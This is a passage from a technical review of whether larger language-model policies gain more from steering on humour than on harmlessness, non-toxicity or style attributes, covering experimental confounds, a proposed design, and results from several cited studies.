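The first confound is the model family and its pretraining data. If the large policy comes from a newer family trained on more or better text, the benefit of that text will be wrongly attributed to size. If the text also contains more jokes and casual conversation, humour's gain in particular will be overestimated. Staying within one family helps, though Canale notes that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes also differ in architecture and pretraining settings. The Pythia family allows a better-controlled comparison, with 16 models trained on the same data in the same order, but its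 largest model has only 12 billion parameters.

Instruction tuning usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so released chat models may already score near the maximum on harmlessness at every size. Harmlessness then has few percentage points left to gain, which exaggerates humour's advantage. If the developer gave the larger models more safety training, the bias is in the opposite direction, because the effect of that training looks like an effect of size. Starting from base models, which have only learned to predict text, avoids both problems.

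Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, can work better at the model size they were tuned on. If they were tuned on the small policy, they may train the large one badly and hide a gain from size. Tuning them on the large policy may instead damage the small one and exaggerate the gain. In Canale's experiment, which used one learning rate throughout, the smallest model made only one successful correction in six runs on false and risky answers, because it lost general knowledge during training. Failures like this in small models make size look more useful, whatever their cause.

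A training recipe can also suit one attribute better than another. Lee and colleagues recovered their collapsed front for humour and helpfulness by drawing training weights near the extremes, which harmlessness and helpfulness hadn't needed. Tuning the recipe only on harmlessness might therefore hide much of what a larger policy could do with humour.

Unequal KL divergence is easy to overlook because policies trained with the same penalty β can still move different distances from their starting points. If the large policy moves further than the small one, part of its gain comes from stronger steering, and the comparison overstates the effect of size. The comparison understates that effect if the large policy moves less. When this happens only in the humour runs, the whole error appears in the estimated interaction between size and attribute. Plotting each score against KL divergence and comparing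 sizes at equal divergence reveals the problem.

To save memory, an experimenter may train the small policy in full but train only a low-rank adapter, a limited set of added parameters, for the large one. That would probably understate the gain from size, especially for attributes that need a big change in behaviour. If humour needs more change than refusal, its extra gain from size would look too small. Using adapters of the same rank at every size is fairer, but in Canale's experiment these still amounted to just under 2% of the smallest model's parameters and only 0.3% of the largest one's.

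Normalising scores separately at each size can hide a gain from size. Suppose the small policy's humour rate ranges from 10% to 30% across requests, and the large policy's from 10% to 50%. Rescaling each range to run from 0 to 1 gives both policies a score of 1 when humour is set to maximum, so the 20-point gain disappears. This biases the estimated gain towards zero, most strongly for the attribute that improved most, so it would hide a real advantage for humour. Calculating one set of scaling constants from all the sizes together avoids this problem.

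Finally, scoring a policy with the reward model that trained it can bias the comparison between sizes. If larger policies produce more replies that the reward model overrates, the comparison will overstate the benefit of size. With a crude joke detector as the reward model, this would probably exaggerate the gain in humour. An independent judge avoids this problem, but Canale warns that a fixed judge may catch a shrinking share of a stronger model's failures. A large policy whose harmful advice was harder to spot would then look safer than it was, exaggerating the gain in harmlessness.

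### A minimal design

The experiment should use base models from one family. Canale recommends testing at least five sizes, with the largest a hundred times the smallest. If the score at each size differs from the overall trend by about 3 points, testing five evenly spaced sizes gives an attribute's gain per tenfold increase in size to within about 6 points, and testing seven gives it to within a little over 4.

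Two attributes are enough to test for an interaction between size and attribute, but not to support a claim about hard attributes in general, since humour and harmlessness differ in many ways besides difficulty. Two hard attributes and two easy ones would be a reasonable minimum, with length among the easy ones because it can be measured without a judge. The experimenters should use a separate pilot to decide which attributes are hard. If they pick the attributes with the lowest scores at the smallest size, some of those scores will be low by chance and will rise at the next size even if size has no effect.

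Every model size should get the same data, reward models and budget for tuning the learning rate. With three training runs per combination, five sizes and four attributes require 60 runs. Canale's main experiment had 67 runs and took 68 GPU hours, but it trained adapters and scored two-choice questions. Reinforcement learning on full replies would take far more GPU time. To study reward model size instead, experimenters would keep the policy fixed and vary the reward model across the same grid.

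Each policy should answer the same set of at least 500 prompts, before steering and at several levels of KL divergence. The prompts should include innocent questions that look dangerous, to catch blanket refusals, and the requests should cover low, medium and high levels of each attribute. A held-out judge from another model family should score the replies. To check the whole procedure, the experimenters can compare two batches of replies from the same policy, where the true gain is zero.

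People should compare replies from the smallest and largest policies without knowing which is which, and pick the funnier or the less harmful one, depending on the attribute. This puts both attributes on the same scale, which is how often readers prefer the larger policy's reply. With 500 independent comparisons per attribute, the difference between the two preference rates has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. People should also grade a sample of replies from every policy size to check that the automated judge doesn't become less accurate as the policies grow.

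The experimenters should publish their main scale and analysis before training starts, and the separate scores for every combination afterwards. The choice of scale matters much less when the scales agree. For example, if humour rose from 30% to 80% while harmlessness rose from 90% to 92%, humour would gain more on all three scales: 50 percentage points against 2, 2.23 against 0.25 in log-odds, and 71% against 20% of failures removed.

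## Do larger policies gain more on humour than on harmlessness?

Larger policies sometimes gain more on humour than on harmlessness. The clearest example is in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), which reports humour and non-toxicity scores for policies of different sizes in three model families. Humour gained more from size in eight of nine comparisons, but the smallest policies already scored between 98% and 100% on non-toxicity, so they had almost no room to improve on it. Several studies that train policies on reward models come close to providing a better test, but each lacks some of the scores needed for the comparison.

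### Two sizes and two attributes, but no table of scores

Mukherjee and colleagues ran a suitable experiment for this comparison. They trained OPT policies with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters on the same assistant data, once with rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness and once with rewards for harmlessness and humour. They used the same reward models at both sizes, including the small joke classifier. However, they published the results as plots of Pareto fronts, without a table of scores, and they discuss differences between training methods rather than model sizes.

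HaM trains five policies together to maximise hypervolume. The HaM paper compares this method with Rewards-in-Context and with SCA, a baseline that trains a separate policy for each weighting. One front dominates another if it has a better point for every point on the other front. The small policy also had two more rounds of training, which included high-scoring generated replies.

| Policy | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and humour | All three attributes |
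|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | HaM dominates both rivals | HaM dominates both rivals | HaM dominates both rivals |
| OPT 6.7B | HaM dominates SCA only | HaM dominates both rivals | The fronts cross |
| OPT 350M, extra rounds | No method dominates | HaM dominates both rivals | HaM dominates both rivals |

At the larger size, HaM loses its clear lead over Rewards-in-Context on helpfulness but keeps it on humour. This does not show that humour benefited more from size, because helpfulness could have risen a great deal under both methods, with Rewards-in-Context improving more.

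Each point in the plots covers only one cluster of prompts, so scores measured from the plots may not show the overall effect of policy size. The point with the most humour probably comes from a cluster where jokes are easy, and it could move a long way between policy sizes while the average over all 200 prompts barely changed.

HaM also depends less on the starting policy than reinforcement learning does. It trains the policy to imitate replies from a dataset, and multiplies each reply's influence by its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. For a single prompt and attribute, the ideal result is

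odds of a funny reply = odds in the dataset × (reward for funny replies / reward for unfunny ones)

If 5% of the dataset's replies are funny, and funny replies score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1, the ideal policy is funny 32% of the time. The formula for this ideal doesn't include the policy's size. A larger policy might come closer to the ideal or apply it better to new prompts, but until the extra rounds it gets no benefit from having written better jokes before training. Even exact scores from this experiment would therefore not show whether a larger policy's own jokes make reinforcement learning more effective.

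### When the attribute changes along with the policy

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) trained policies with 125 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each policy had a reward for length and a second reward that was different for each policy. The table compares the paper's method, PAMA, with training on a fixed weighted sum of the rewards.

| Policy | Prompts | Second attribute | PAMA's score | Fixed weighting's score |
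|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125M | Film reviews | Positive sentiment | 2.32 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | Assistant questions | Humour | Rises steadily (curve only) | Rises slightly, then levels off |
| Llama 2 7B | Assistant questions | Harmlessness | 0.44 | −0.13 |

The paper's appendix describes the smallest experiment in one sentence as a test of humour, but the experiment's set-up and results table both list sentiment. Humour and harmlessness were therefore each tested at only one policy size, so we can't measure how much either gains from a larger policy or compare the two gains.

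Length is the only attribute with scores at more than one size, but those scores aren't comparable. The reward is the number of characters divided by 140. For the smallest policy, He and Maghsudi capped it at 1.5, and for the other two at about 29. PAMA's average length reward was 1.42 at 125 million parameters and 3.14 at 7 billion, but the cap made 3.14 impossible for the smallest policy. The two policies also wrote different kinds of text, and only the larger one was first trained to imitate good assistant replies.

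The results for Llama 2 7B also show why a higher harmlessness score doesn't necessarily mean better steering overall. The goal was to write replies that were both harmless and long. PAMA had the best harmlessness score, but its replies were about 440 characters long, compared with about 750 for the fixed weighting. MGDA-UB, which adjusts the weights during training, had the worst harmlessness score, −0.28, but its replies averaged about 1,270 characters. No method beats another on both measures, so the three could be points on the same trade-off. A harmlessness model that gave short refusals high scores would produce this pattern, but we'd need to read the replies to know whether that happened.

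On GPT-2 XL, the fixed weighting made the replies longer but had little effect on humour. This could be due to the reward units rather than to humour being hard to steer. The length reward rises by one point for every extra 140 characters, up to 29 points, while a joke classifier's score probably covers a much smaller range. Unless the experimenters rescale the rewards, the policy can gain much more by writing longer replies than by writing funnier ones.

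PAMA deals with this imbalance by training only on replies that score higher than expected on every attribute. The strength of each update equals the smaller of the two improvements. If a reply exceeds its expected humour reward by 0.2 and its expected length reward by 1.5, the strength is 0.2. If it is long but no funnier than expected, the policy learns nothing from it. This rule sets the weights automatically, so the user can't ask for more or less humour. PAMA therefore produces a single compromise policy, and its scores don't measure how closely a policy follows different requests.

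### Several backbones, but not several sizes

Some multi-reward studies test more than one backbone, the pretrained model from which the policy starts. This helps show the effect of size only if the backbones include two sizes from one family. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports language-model experiments on models with seven billion parameters. Comparing families at that size could show that one family is easier to steer than another, but not that larger policies are easier to steer than smaller ones.

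Their method would still suit a comparison between sizes. It maximises one attribute while keeping the others above a chosen minimum, and it measures each attribute as the probability that a person prefers the policy's reply to a reference reply. An experimenter could require a small and a large policy each to win at least half their comparisons on harmlessness, and measure how often each wins on humour. A second test would set the minimum on humour and maximise harmlessness. All four results would be win rates against the same reference replies, so humour and harmlessness would be on the same scale. The minimum would also prevent either policy from becoming funnier by giving up too much harmlessness.

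The comparison needs humour and harmlessness scores for policies of two sizes. Li and colleagues report both scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues' work on Llama 2 7B can't provide the other two, because it uses a different model family and method at nearly the same size. *HELPSTEER* uses models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, but only the larger one is the policy, so it can't provide a comparison between policy sizes either.

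### Steering the policy's activations

Gurgurov and colleagues steer the policy by changing its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent the text so far. This requires no reward model and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. For each attribute, they ran 900 texts that had it and 900 that didn't through the policy, and subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. For humour, the difference is a direction from unfunny text towards funny text, and adding some of it to the activations while the policy writes pushes the reply towards humour.

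The simpler version of the method adds the same amount at every layer and every word. The gated version calculates the amount each time from the current activations, using a small formula trained on 60 example replies. Most of those replies came from one larger model, so policies of every size learned from the same humorous examples. The reference for comparison was prompting, which for humour meant adding "Respond humorously" to the question.

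Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged humour from 0 to 2. Full marks required only jokes, wit or a playful tone, so the scale leaves little room to reward better jokes. For non-toxicity, a safety classifier judged replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language towards groups of people. Non-toxicity is narrower than harmlessness, which also covers dangerous instructions, for example.

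Prompting averaged 83.9 for humour and 99.8 for non-toxicity across nine chat models. The fixed vector averaged 61.5 and 99.0, and the gated vector 75.8 and 99.8. Seven of the nine models belong to families with more than one size. Each cell below gives the humour score, then the non-toxicity score.

| Policy | Prompting | Fixed vector | Gated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 76.6 / 99.4 | 79.9 / 98.9 | 81.8 / 100.0 |
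| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.1 / 100.0 | 88.2 / 99.4 | 89.4 / 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 82.4 / 100.0 | 94.7 / 98.3 | 92.8 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 89.3 / 99.4 | 68.4 / 98.9 | 86.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.2 / 100.0 | 87.1 / 99.4 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.8 / 99.4 | 52.6 / 98.9 | 63.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0 / 99.4 | 41.2 / 98.9 | 87.2 / 99.4 |

In the Qwen family, the gap between the two attributes narrows with each increase in size under all three methods. With the fixed vector, it falls from 19.0 points to 11.2 and then to 3.6. The gap also narrows under all three methods in the Gemma family, falling from 30.5 to 12.3 points with the fixed vector. In the Llama family, it narrows with prompting and the gated vector but widens from 46.3 to 57.7 points with the fixed vector. The Llama policies come from different releases, so they may differ in more than size.

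### Why non-toxicity is a poor comparison

The policies were non-toxic even without steering, apparently because of their developers' safety training. When the prompt told them to use toxic language about a group, seven of the nine scored zero for toxicity, meaning the classifier found nothing unsafe or even controversial in their replies. A steering method that did nothing would probably score about 99 for harmlessness.

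Something like this may have happened with the fixed vector on Aya Expanse 8B, one of the two models without a second size. It scored 99.4 for non-toxicity but 3.3 for humour, although prompting gave the model a humour score of 95.3. Gurgurov and colleagues tried steering strengths up to only about 2% of the typical size of Aya's activations, compared with at least 4% for every other model, and this may have been too weak to make its output humorous. Leaving Aya out raises the fixed vector's average humour score from 61.5 to 68.8. But Llama 3.1 8B scored only 41.2 for humour with a range that went above 8%, so weak steering can't be the whole explanation.

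The non-toxicity scores also move in steps of about 0.56 points, as they would with 90 replies and half marks for controversial ones. The Gemma family's gain with the fixed vector, from 98.9 to 99.4, is therefore one step. That step is 50% of non-toxicity's shortfall from a perfect score, while humour's gain of 18.7 points is 59% of its shortfall. If the classifier had judged one more controversial reply to be safe, the larger policy would have scored 100 and non-toxicity would have gained a larger share of its shortfall than humour did.

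### Humour against attributes with room to improve

Truthfulness makes a fairer comparison. Gurgurov and colleagues measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The small Qwen and Gemma policies scored between 70 and 80, so they had plenty of room to improve. The truthfulness score also includes a mark for answering the question, as the humour score does.

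Informality also had room to improve, and by its average scores it was harder to steer than humour. It scored 41.5 with prompting, 48.1 with the fixed vector and 15.4 with the gated vector. If harder attributes generally gained more from size, informality should have gained a lot. The table gives the change in each score from the smallest to the largest policy in the family.

| Family and method | Humour | Truthfulness | Informality |
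|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompting | +5.8 | +5.6 | −24.3 |
| Qwen, fixed vector | +14.8 | +14.6 | +11.8 |
| Qwen, gated vector | +11.0 | +7.3 | −37.0 |
| Gemma, prompting | +1.9 | +12.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemma, fixed vector | +18.7 | +8.2 | +13.7 |
| Gemma, gated vector | +11.6 | +7.3 | −4.3 |

Humour and truthfulness gained similar amounts on average, 10.6 and 9.3 points, while informality lost 7.1. Informality improved only with the fixed vector. Its scores with the gated vector were so low that something about the gates or their training examples probably didn't suit it. But informality also fell in both families with plain prompting, which uses neither the gates nor those examples.

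Humour's large advantage over non-toxicity nearly disappears when humour is compared with an attribute that has a similar amount left to gain, and a harder attribute can get worse with size. These results count against a general rule that harder attributes gain more. Humour and truthfulness may still improve for different reasons. Larger models know more facts, which would make them more truthful even without steering, and the tables don't include the scores for unsteered policies needed to separate this effect from that of steering.

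The larger policy also did not raise the average score across all 23 targets, which include nine languages and several undesirable behaviours such as giving biased answers. The gated vector scored 87.2 on the Qwen policy with 3 billion parameters and 87.1 on the one with 14 billion, while prompting fell from 84.0 to 79.5. Some of that fall may be welcome, since a safer model should be harder to push towards toxic or biased text.

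### What the larger policies became better at

A larger policy could score higher for humour because it is better at being funny or because the steering vector works better on it. The Gemma results favour the second explanation. Gemma 2 2B scored 89.3 when the prompt asked for humour, so it could already write replies that the judge found funny. With the fixed vector, it scored only 68.4. The 9B model scored 1.9 points higher than the 2B model with prompting and 18.7 points higher with the fixed vector. If the larger policy had mainly been better at being funny, its prompted score should have risen more, although it had less room to improve.

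A single direction may capture humour better in larger models. Or the steering strengths that Gurgurov and colleagues tried may have suited the larger policy better. They used one range of strengths for each family, even though the typical size of the activations differed by about half between Gemma policies. Either way, the gain might not carry over to a policy trained on reward models, because that method doesn't steer by adding a vector.

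The way they calculate the humour score allows for another explanation. It is the harmonic mean of the humour rating and a rating for relevance, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For ratings a and b, that is

2ab / (a + b)

If a policy's humour rating stays at 0.8 while its relevance rises from 0.8 to 1, its combined score rises from 0.80 to 0.89. The policy appears to have become funnier when only its relevance has improved. The non-toxicity score has no relevance component, so it can't rise in this way.

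The small Qwen and Gemma policies scored above 92 under every method when the target was serious writing. That score includes relevance, so they could evidently answer the questions when they didn't have to be funny. Any loss of relevance must therefore have come from joking, or from steering hard enough to produce jokes. A larger policy may be better at answering the question while joking, which users would appreciate, but that is a different skill from being funnier.

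### When the request also names a language

Gurgurov and colleagues also steered two attributes at once, a behaviour and one of nine languages. In this setting, the effect of size for the two Llama policies depends on the method.

| Method and target, averaged over nine languages | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, humour | 79.5 | 70.4 | −9.1 |
| Prompting, non-toxicity | 83.2 | 90.0 | +6.8 |
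| Jointly trained gates, humour | 65.2 | 80.2 | +15.0 |
| Jointly trained gates, non-toxicity | 97.2 | 99.3 | +2.1 |

With prompting, humour falls and non-toxicity rises, so non-toxicity gains more however the scores are rescaled. With gates trained together for both attributes, humour gains more.

Much of the larger Llama policy's deficit in humour under prompting comes from replies in the wrong language, because the scores also measure whether the reply is in the requested language. The humour questions came in several languages, and the larger policy often failed to switch to English when asked. Its combined score for humour in English was 28.9, compared with 80.6 for the smaller policy. For non-toxicity in English, both scored 99.2, probably because the ToxiGen prompts were already in English. When English is excluded, the larger policy's deficit in humour shrinks from 9.1 points to 3.7.

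### How certain the humour gains are

Each single-attribute humour score comes from 90 replies, with ten questions in each of nine languages. If we treat every reply as a success or failure, the 95% margin on the gain between two sizes is roughly 8 to 12 points in the Qwen and Gemma families. In both families, the gains with the fixed and gated vectors exceed their margins, but the gains with prompting don't and could be due to chance. The average gains for humour and truthfulness differ by 1.3 points, which is far too little to be meaningful.

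These margins assume 90 independent replies. But the questions come from a parallel benchmark, so the 90 prompts may be the same ten questions in nine languages. If each question were equally hard to joke about in every language, the margins would be three times as wide, and none of the humour gains in the Qwen and Gemma families would exceed them.

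## Do larger models follow requests about style more exactly?

Larger models come closer to the amount of change a user asks for, but they still change things the user didn't mention. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) found this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* when they asked models of different sizes to rewrite texts. They scored the rewrites with fixed formulas, so no judge model could bias the comparison.

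The four attributes were reading difficulty, formality, lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is) and length. The study didn't include humour or harmlessness, so it can't compare them. It does measure how well policies match requests and how many side effects they cause, which are two aspects of steerability.

### Measuring the distance from the request

| Attribute | Formula | Values that count as 0 and 1 |
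|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59 (Flesch-Kincaid grade) | 2.8 and 12.9 |
| Formality | 50, plus half the percentage of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, minus half the percentage of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 and 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average length of the stretches of text in which at least 72% of the words are distinct | 44.8 and 128.5 |
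| Length | Number of words | 78 and 1,509 |

The last column covers the middle 95% of 8,303 texts, taken from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and recaps of TV episodes. Rescaling puts all four attributes on the same range, so a text's four scores give it a position, like a point on a map. Call the source text's position z₀, the position the user asked for z\*, and the rewrite's position ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the last two:

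steering error = ‖z\* − ẑ‖

Chang and colleagues split this error into a part that lies along the line from the source to the target and a part at right angles to that line. Each part then gets its own measure:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration measures how far the rewrite falls short of the target or overshoots it, as a share of the requested change. Returning the text unchanged scores 1. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that is perpendicular to the requested change, which equals the sine of the angle between the two. A perfect rewrite scores 0 on all three measures.

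One example is a news article about a talent-show judge who lost her job for accusing a contestant of copying her husband's style. The instruction was to make the article much more informal and change nothing else. On the two attributes considered, reading difficulty and formality, the article scored 0.70 and 0.57, and the target was about 0.70 and 0. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for this task wrote that the judge was "just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now", and its rewrite scored 0.97 for reading difficulty and 0 for formality.

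- Steering error: √(0.27² + 0²) = 0.27
- Miscalibration: about 0 / 0.57 = 0
- Orthogonality: 0.27 / √(0.57² + 0.27²) = 0.27 / 0.63 = 0.43

The policy removed exactly as much formality as the user wanted, so the whole error comes from a side effect, an increase in measured reading difficulty. The rewrite used slang in long, rambling sentences, averaging 33 words instead of 23, and the formula treats long sentences as hard to read.

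Formulas always give the same text the same score, but they only approximate what readers mean by words like "formal". When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two versions was, for example, harder to read or more formal, its answers matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on both reading difficulty and formality, and 67% on lexical diversity. Some of the mismatches are probably errors by Llama, since it is a small model.

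### What happened as the policies grew

The main test used 64 source texts with 32 requests each, or 2,048 rewrites per policy. Each request was to change three of the four attributes, picked at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7 each and leave the fourth alone. Chang and colleagues chose the texts and targets to cover the whole range evenly, so that unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones.

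The prompt described the changes in ordinary words, with "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for those over 0.5. Because "slightly" could mean 0.12 or 0.18, the scoring sorted the requested and actual changes into the same set of broad bins. The prompt also included an instruction for the policy to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

Median miscalibration was about a third lower for Llama 3.1 70B (0.455) than for Llama 3.1 8B (0.667), but steering error hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer release, still had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model given a single attempt with the default prompt.

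An orthogonality of 0.718 means moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. At 45 degrees, every step towards the target comes with an equal step sideways. Suppose the requested change has a total length of 0.6, about the combined length of three perpendicular changes of 0.35, and several policies all move at 45 degrees to the requested direction.

| Policy | Progress towards target | Sideways movement | Miscalibration | Steering error |
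|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the text unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Small | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Perfectly calibrated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The invented policies in the middle rows have nearly the same miscalibration as the two real Llama 3.1 policies. Between these invented policies, miscalibration falls by a third, but steering error falls by only about 5%, because the larger policy makes every change more strongly, including the unwanted ones. When a policy is 45 degrees off course, progress past the halfway point increases the total error, and a perfectly calibrated policy ends up as far from the target as one that does nothing. The published figures are medians over many requests and don't combine this neatly, but the same geometry limits how much improving calibration can help.

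Changing the prompt also improved calibration. When the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B included specific editing instructions and no longer said to change nothing else, the model's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, slightly better than the 70B policy with the default prompt. Perhaps the order to change nothing else made the small policy edit too little, and part of the apparent effect of size is a greater tendency to edit. Side effects remained severe under every prompt that Chang and colleagues tried.

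Among OpenAI's GPT models, Qwen3, and the versions of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning, larger or newer models also had lower miscalibration and much the same orthogonality. GPT-4.1 had the lowest steering error of all, 0.429. But the study's published results by size all combine the four attributes, so they can't show whether, for example, size helped more with formality than with length.

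### When one attribute drags another along

Text that is harder to read is often more formal too, even though the readability formula counts syllables and sentence lengths and the formality formula counts parts of speech. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well.

This entanglement makes some requests harder than others. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 on requests to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 on requests to move them in opposite directions. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's 70B model and Qwen3 32B also did worse on requests that went against the usual correlation. These are the largest models tested in each family, and Chang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for smaller ones, so we don't know whether entanglement weakens with size.

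Text can be both formal and easy to read, as one Reddit post shows. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make the post more formal but easier to read, it called a night out a "nocturnal excursion" that "commenced at 9pm". This was more formal, but it raised the reading level from grade 6.0 to grade 13.2. After training, the model described an evening that "lasted from 9pm to 8am". This version still used more nouns and longer words than the original, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which brought the reading level down to grade 5.8.

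The source texts might have caused the entanglement, since several of the attributes are correlated in them. To check, Chang and colleagues predicted the scores of Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites from the source text and the request, then examined the variation that the prediction left unexplained. Many pairs of attributes that were positively correlated in the source texts were negatively correlated in this unexplained variation. This preliminary result suggests that the model itself adds links between attributes.

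Because attributes are entangled, comparisons between them depend on the mix of requests. If most requests for formal text also ask for text that is harder to read, formality will look easy to steer. A test with more requests for formal but simple text could give different results for the same policies.

### Four attempts from a small policy

Llama 3.1 8B could produce better rewrites than it usually did. Chang and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling on it, keeping the rewrite with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the median error fell to 0.404 and orthogonality to 0.673, so the 8B model beat every larger model that had a single attempt. If compute per rewrite is proportional to the number of parameters, four rewrites from an 8B model take less than half the compute of one from a 70B model.

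The comparison was not entirely fair, because the selection used the same formulas as the final scoring, while the larger policies had one attempt and no access to their scores. A proper comparison would give a 70B policy four attempts, but the study tried repeated sampling only on the 8B model. Returns also diminished quickly, as each doubling of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

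### Training the small policy on the formulas

If good rewrites exist but are rare, reinforcement learning should make them more common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,072 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality while leaving the other unchanged. The reward rose as steering error fell, so training needed no reward model. They tested the trained model on 1,024 requests about texts it had not seen. The figures below are averages over two attributes, so they can't be compared with the four-attribute medians.

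| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, average miscalibration was almost exactly the same as if the policy had returned every text unchanged. It did return the text unchanged for 135 of the 1,024 requests. Training on the full steering error stopped this and cut the average error by 60%, much more than choosing from 128 attempts did.

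The results from the two partial rewards show why a policy needs to learn to hit the target and avoid side effects at the same time. A reward based only on miscalibration more than doubled the side effects. Rewarding only orthogonality nearly eliminated them, but the policy then missed the target by more than if it had left the text alone. That reward does not penalize going far past the target or directly away from it.

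Side effects did not improve overall, since orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.160. But the earlier figure is misleadingly low, because an unchanged text has no side effects. Chang and colleagues also tested requests that changed both attributes, and report that training almost removed the gap in orthogonality between these requests and the others.

| Request | Orthogonality before training | Orthogonality after training |
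|---|---|---|
| Same direction (harder and more formal, or easier and less formal) | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |

They interpret this as better independent control of the two attributes. But the gap closed mainly because performance on the easier kind of request got worse, while the harder kind improved by only 0.013. The trained policy performs more evenly on the two kinds, which is some evidence of disentanglement, but both now produce about as many side effects as the harder kind did before training.

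Chang and colleagues did not train a larger model this way, but they suggest that larger models might gain more. A model that already makes bigger changes in response to a request would have an advantage in training, but it would also have less miscalibration to remove. The experiment can't show which matters more.

### Formality and length in newer models

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested whether control improves with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They asked for text with a given formality between 0 and 1 and scored the result with a trained classifier. Coverage, the share of that range that a model can reach from at least 90% of opening messages, rose steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the match between requested and measured formality improved little beyond about 4 billion.

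Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues point out that choosing the formality at random would miss by 0.33. Always writing with a formality of 0.5 would miss by exactly 0.25, so the largest model did no better on this measure than a model that can't be steered. However, the formality of its text did rise with the formality requested, which wouldn't happen if it always wrote at 0.5.

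Here too, examples and feedback made more difference than model size. With five examples in the prompt and feedback over five turns of conversation, Qwen3 4B had a median error of only 0.09.

The same experiments suggest that control of different attributes improves at different model sizes. Control of formality improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Control of string length, where the model had to write between one and ten characters, also improved most in that range but continued to improve up to 14 billion. Control of average word length improved sharply at 4 billion. Comparing only the two smallest models could therefore suggest that formality benefits more from size than word length does, even though comparing the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models could suggest the opposite.

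### Humour on the same scale as formality

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested six attributes, including humour but not harmlessness, in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*. They prompted each model for five versions of a text, one at each level of the attribute from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 then compared the versions in pairs. The score is the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged order, where 1 means the orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The table averages the results for arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 items of each.

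| Attribute | Llama 3B | Llama 11B | Change | Gemma 4B | Gemma 12B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.41 | 0.77 | +0.36 | 0.69 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.59 | 0.83 | +0.24 | 0.82 | 0.98 | +0.16 |
| Formality | 0.74 | 0.88 | +0.15 | 0.89 | 0.97 | +0.08 |
| Politeness | 0.64 | 0.78 | +0.14 | 0.83 | 0.97 | +0.14 |
| Assertiveness | 0.63 | 0.69 | +0.06 | 0.84 | 0.97 | +0.14 |
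| Clarity | 0.08 | 0.21 | +0.13 | 0.01 | 0.53 | +0.52 |

Humour gained more than formality in both families and on all three tasks. Its average gain was larger by 0.21 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, with 95% margins of roughly 0.08 and 0.05 based on the variation between items. Formality had less room to improve, but this does not entirely explain the difference, because the larger Llama removed 60% of the smaller one's shortfall on humour and 56% on formality, and the larger Gemma removed 83% and 73%.

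This evidence that humour gains more from size is stronger than a comparison with an attribute that was already near its maximum. It still doesn't establish that harder attributes gain more in general. Clarity was the hardest attribute for both small models, and it gained the most in Gemma, but in Llama it gained less than humour, persuasiveness, formality or politeness.

A rank correlation also can't detect miscalibration. A policy whose five versions ranged only from very serious to slightly less serious would score 1 if the judge could tell them apart. The larger policies became better at ordering degrees of humour, but a user who asked for level 4 might still get something closer to level 2.

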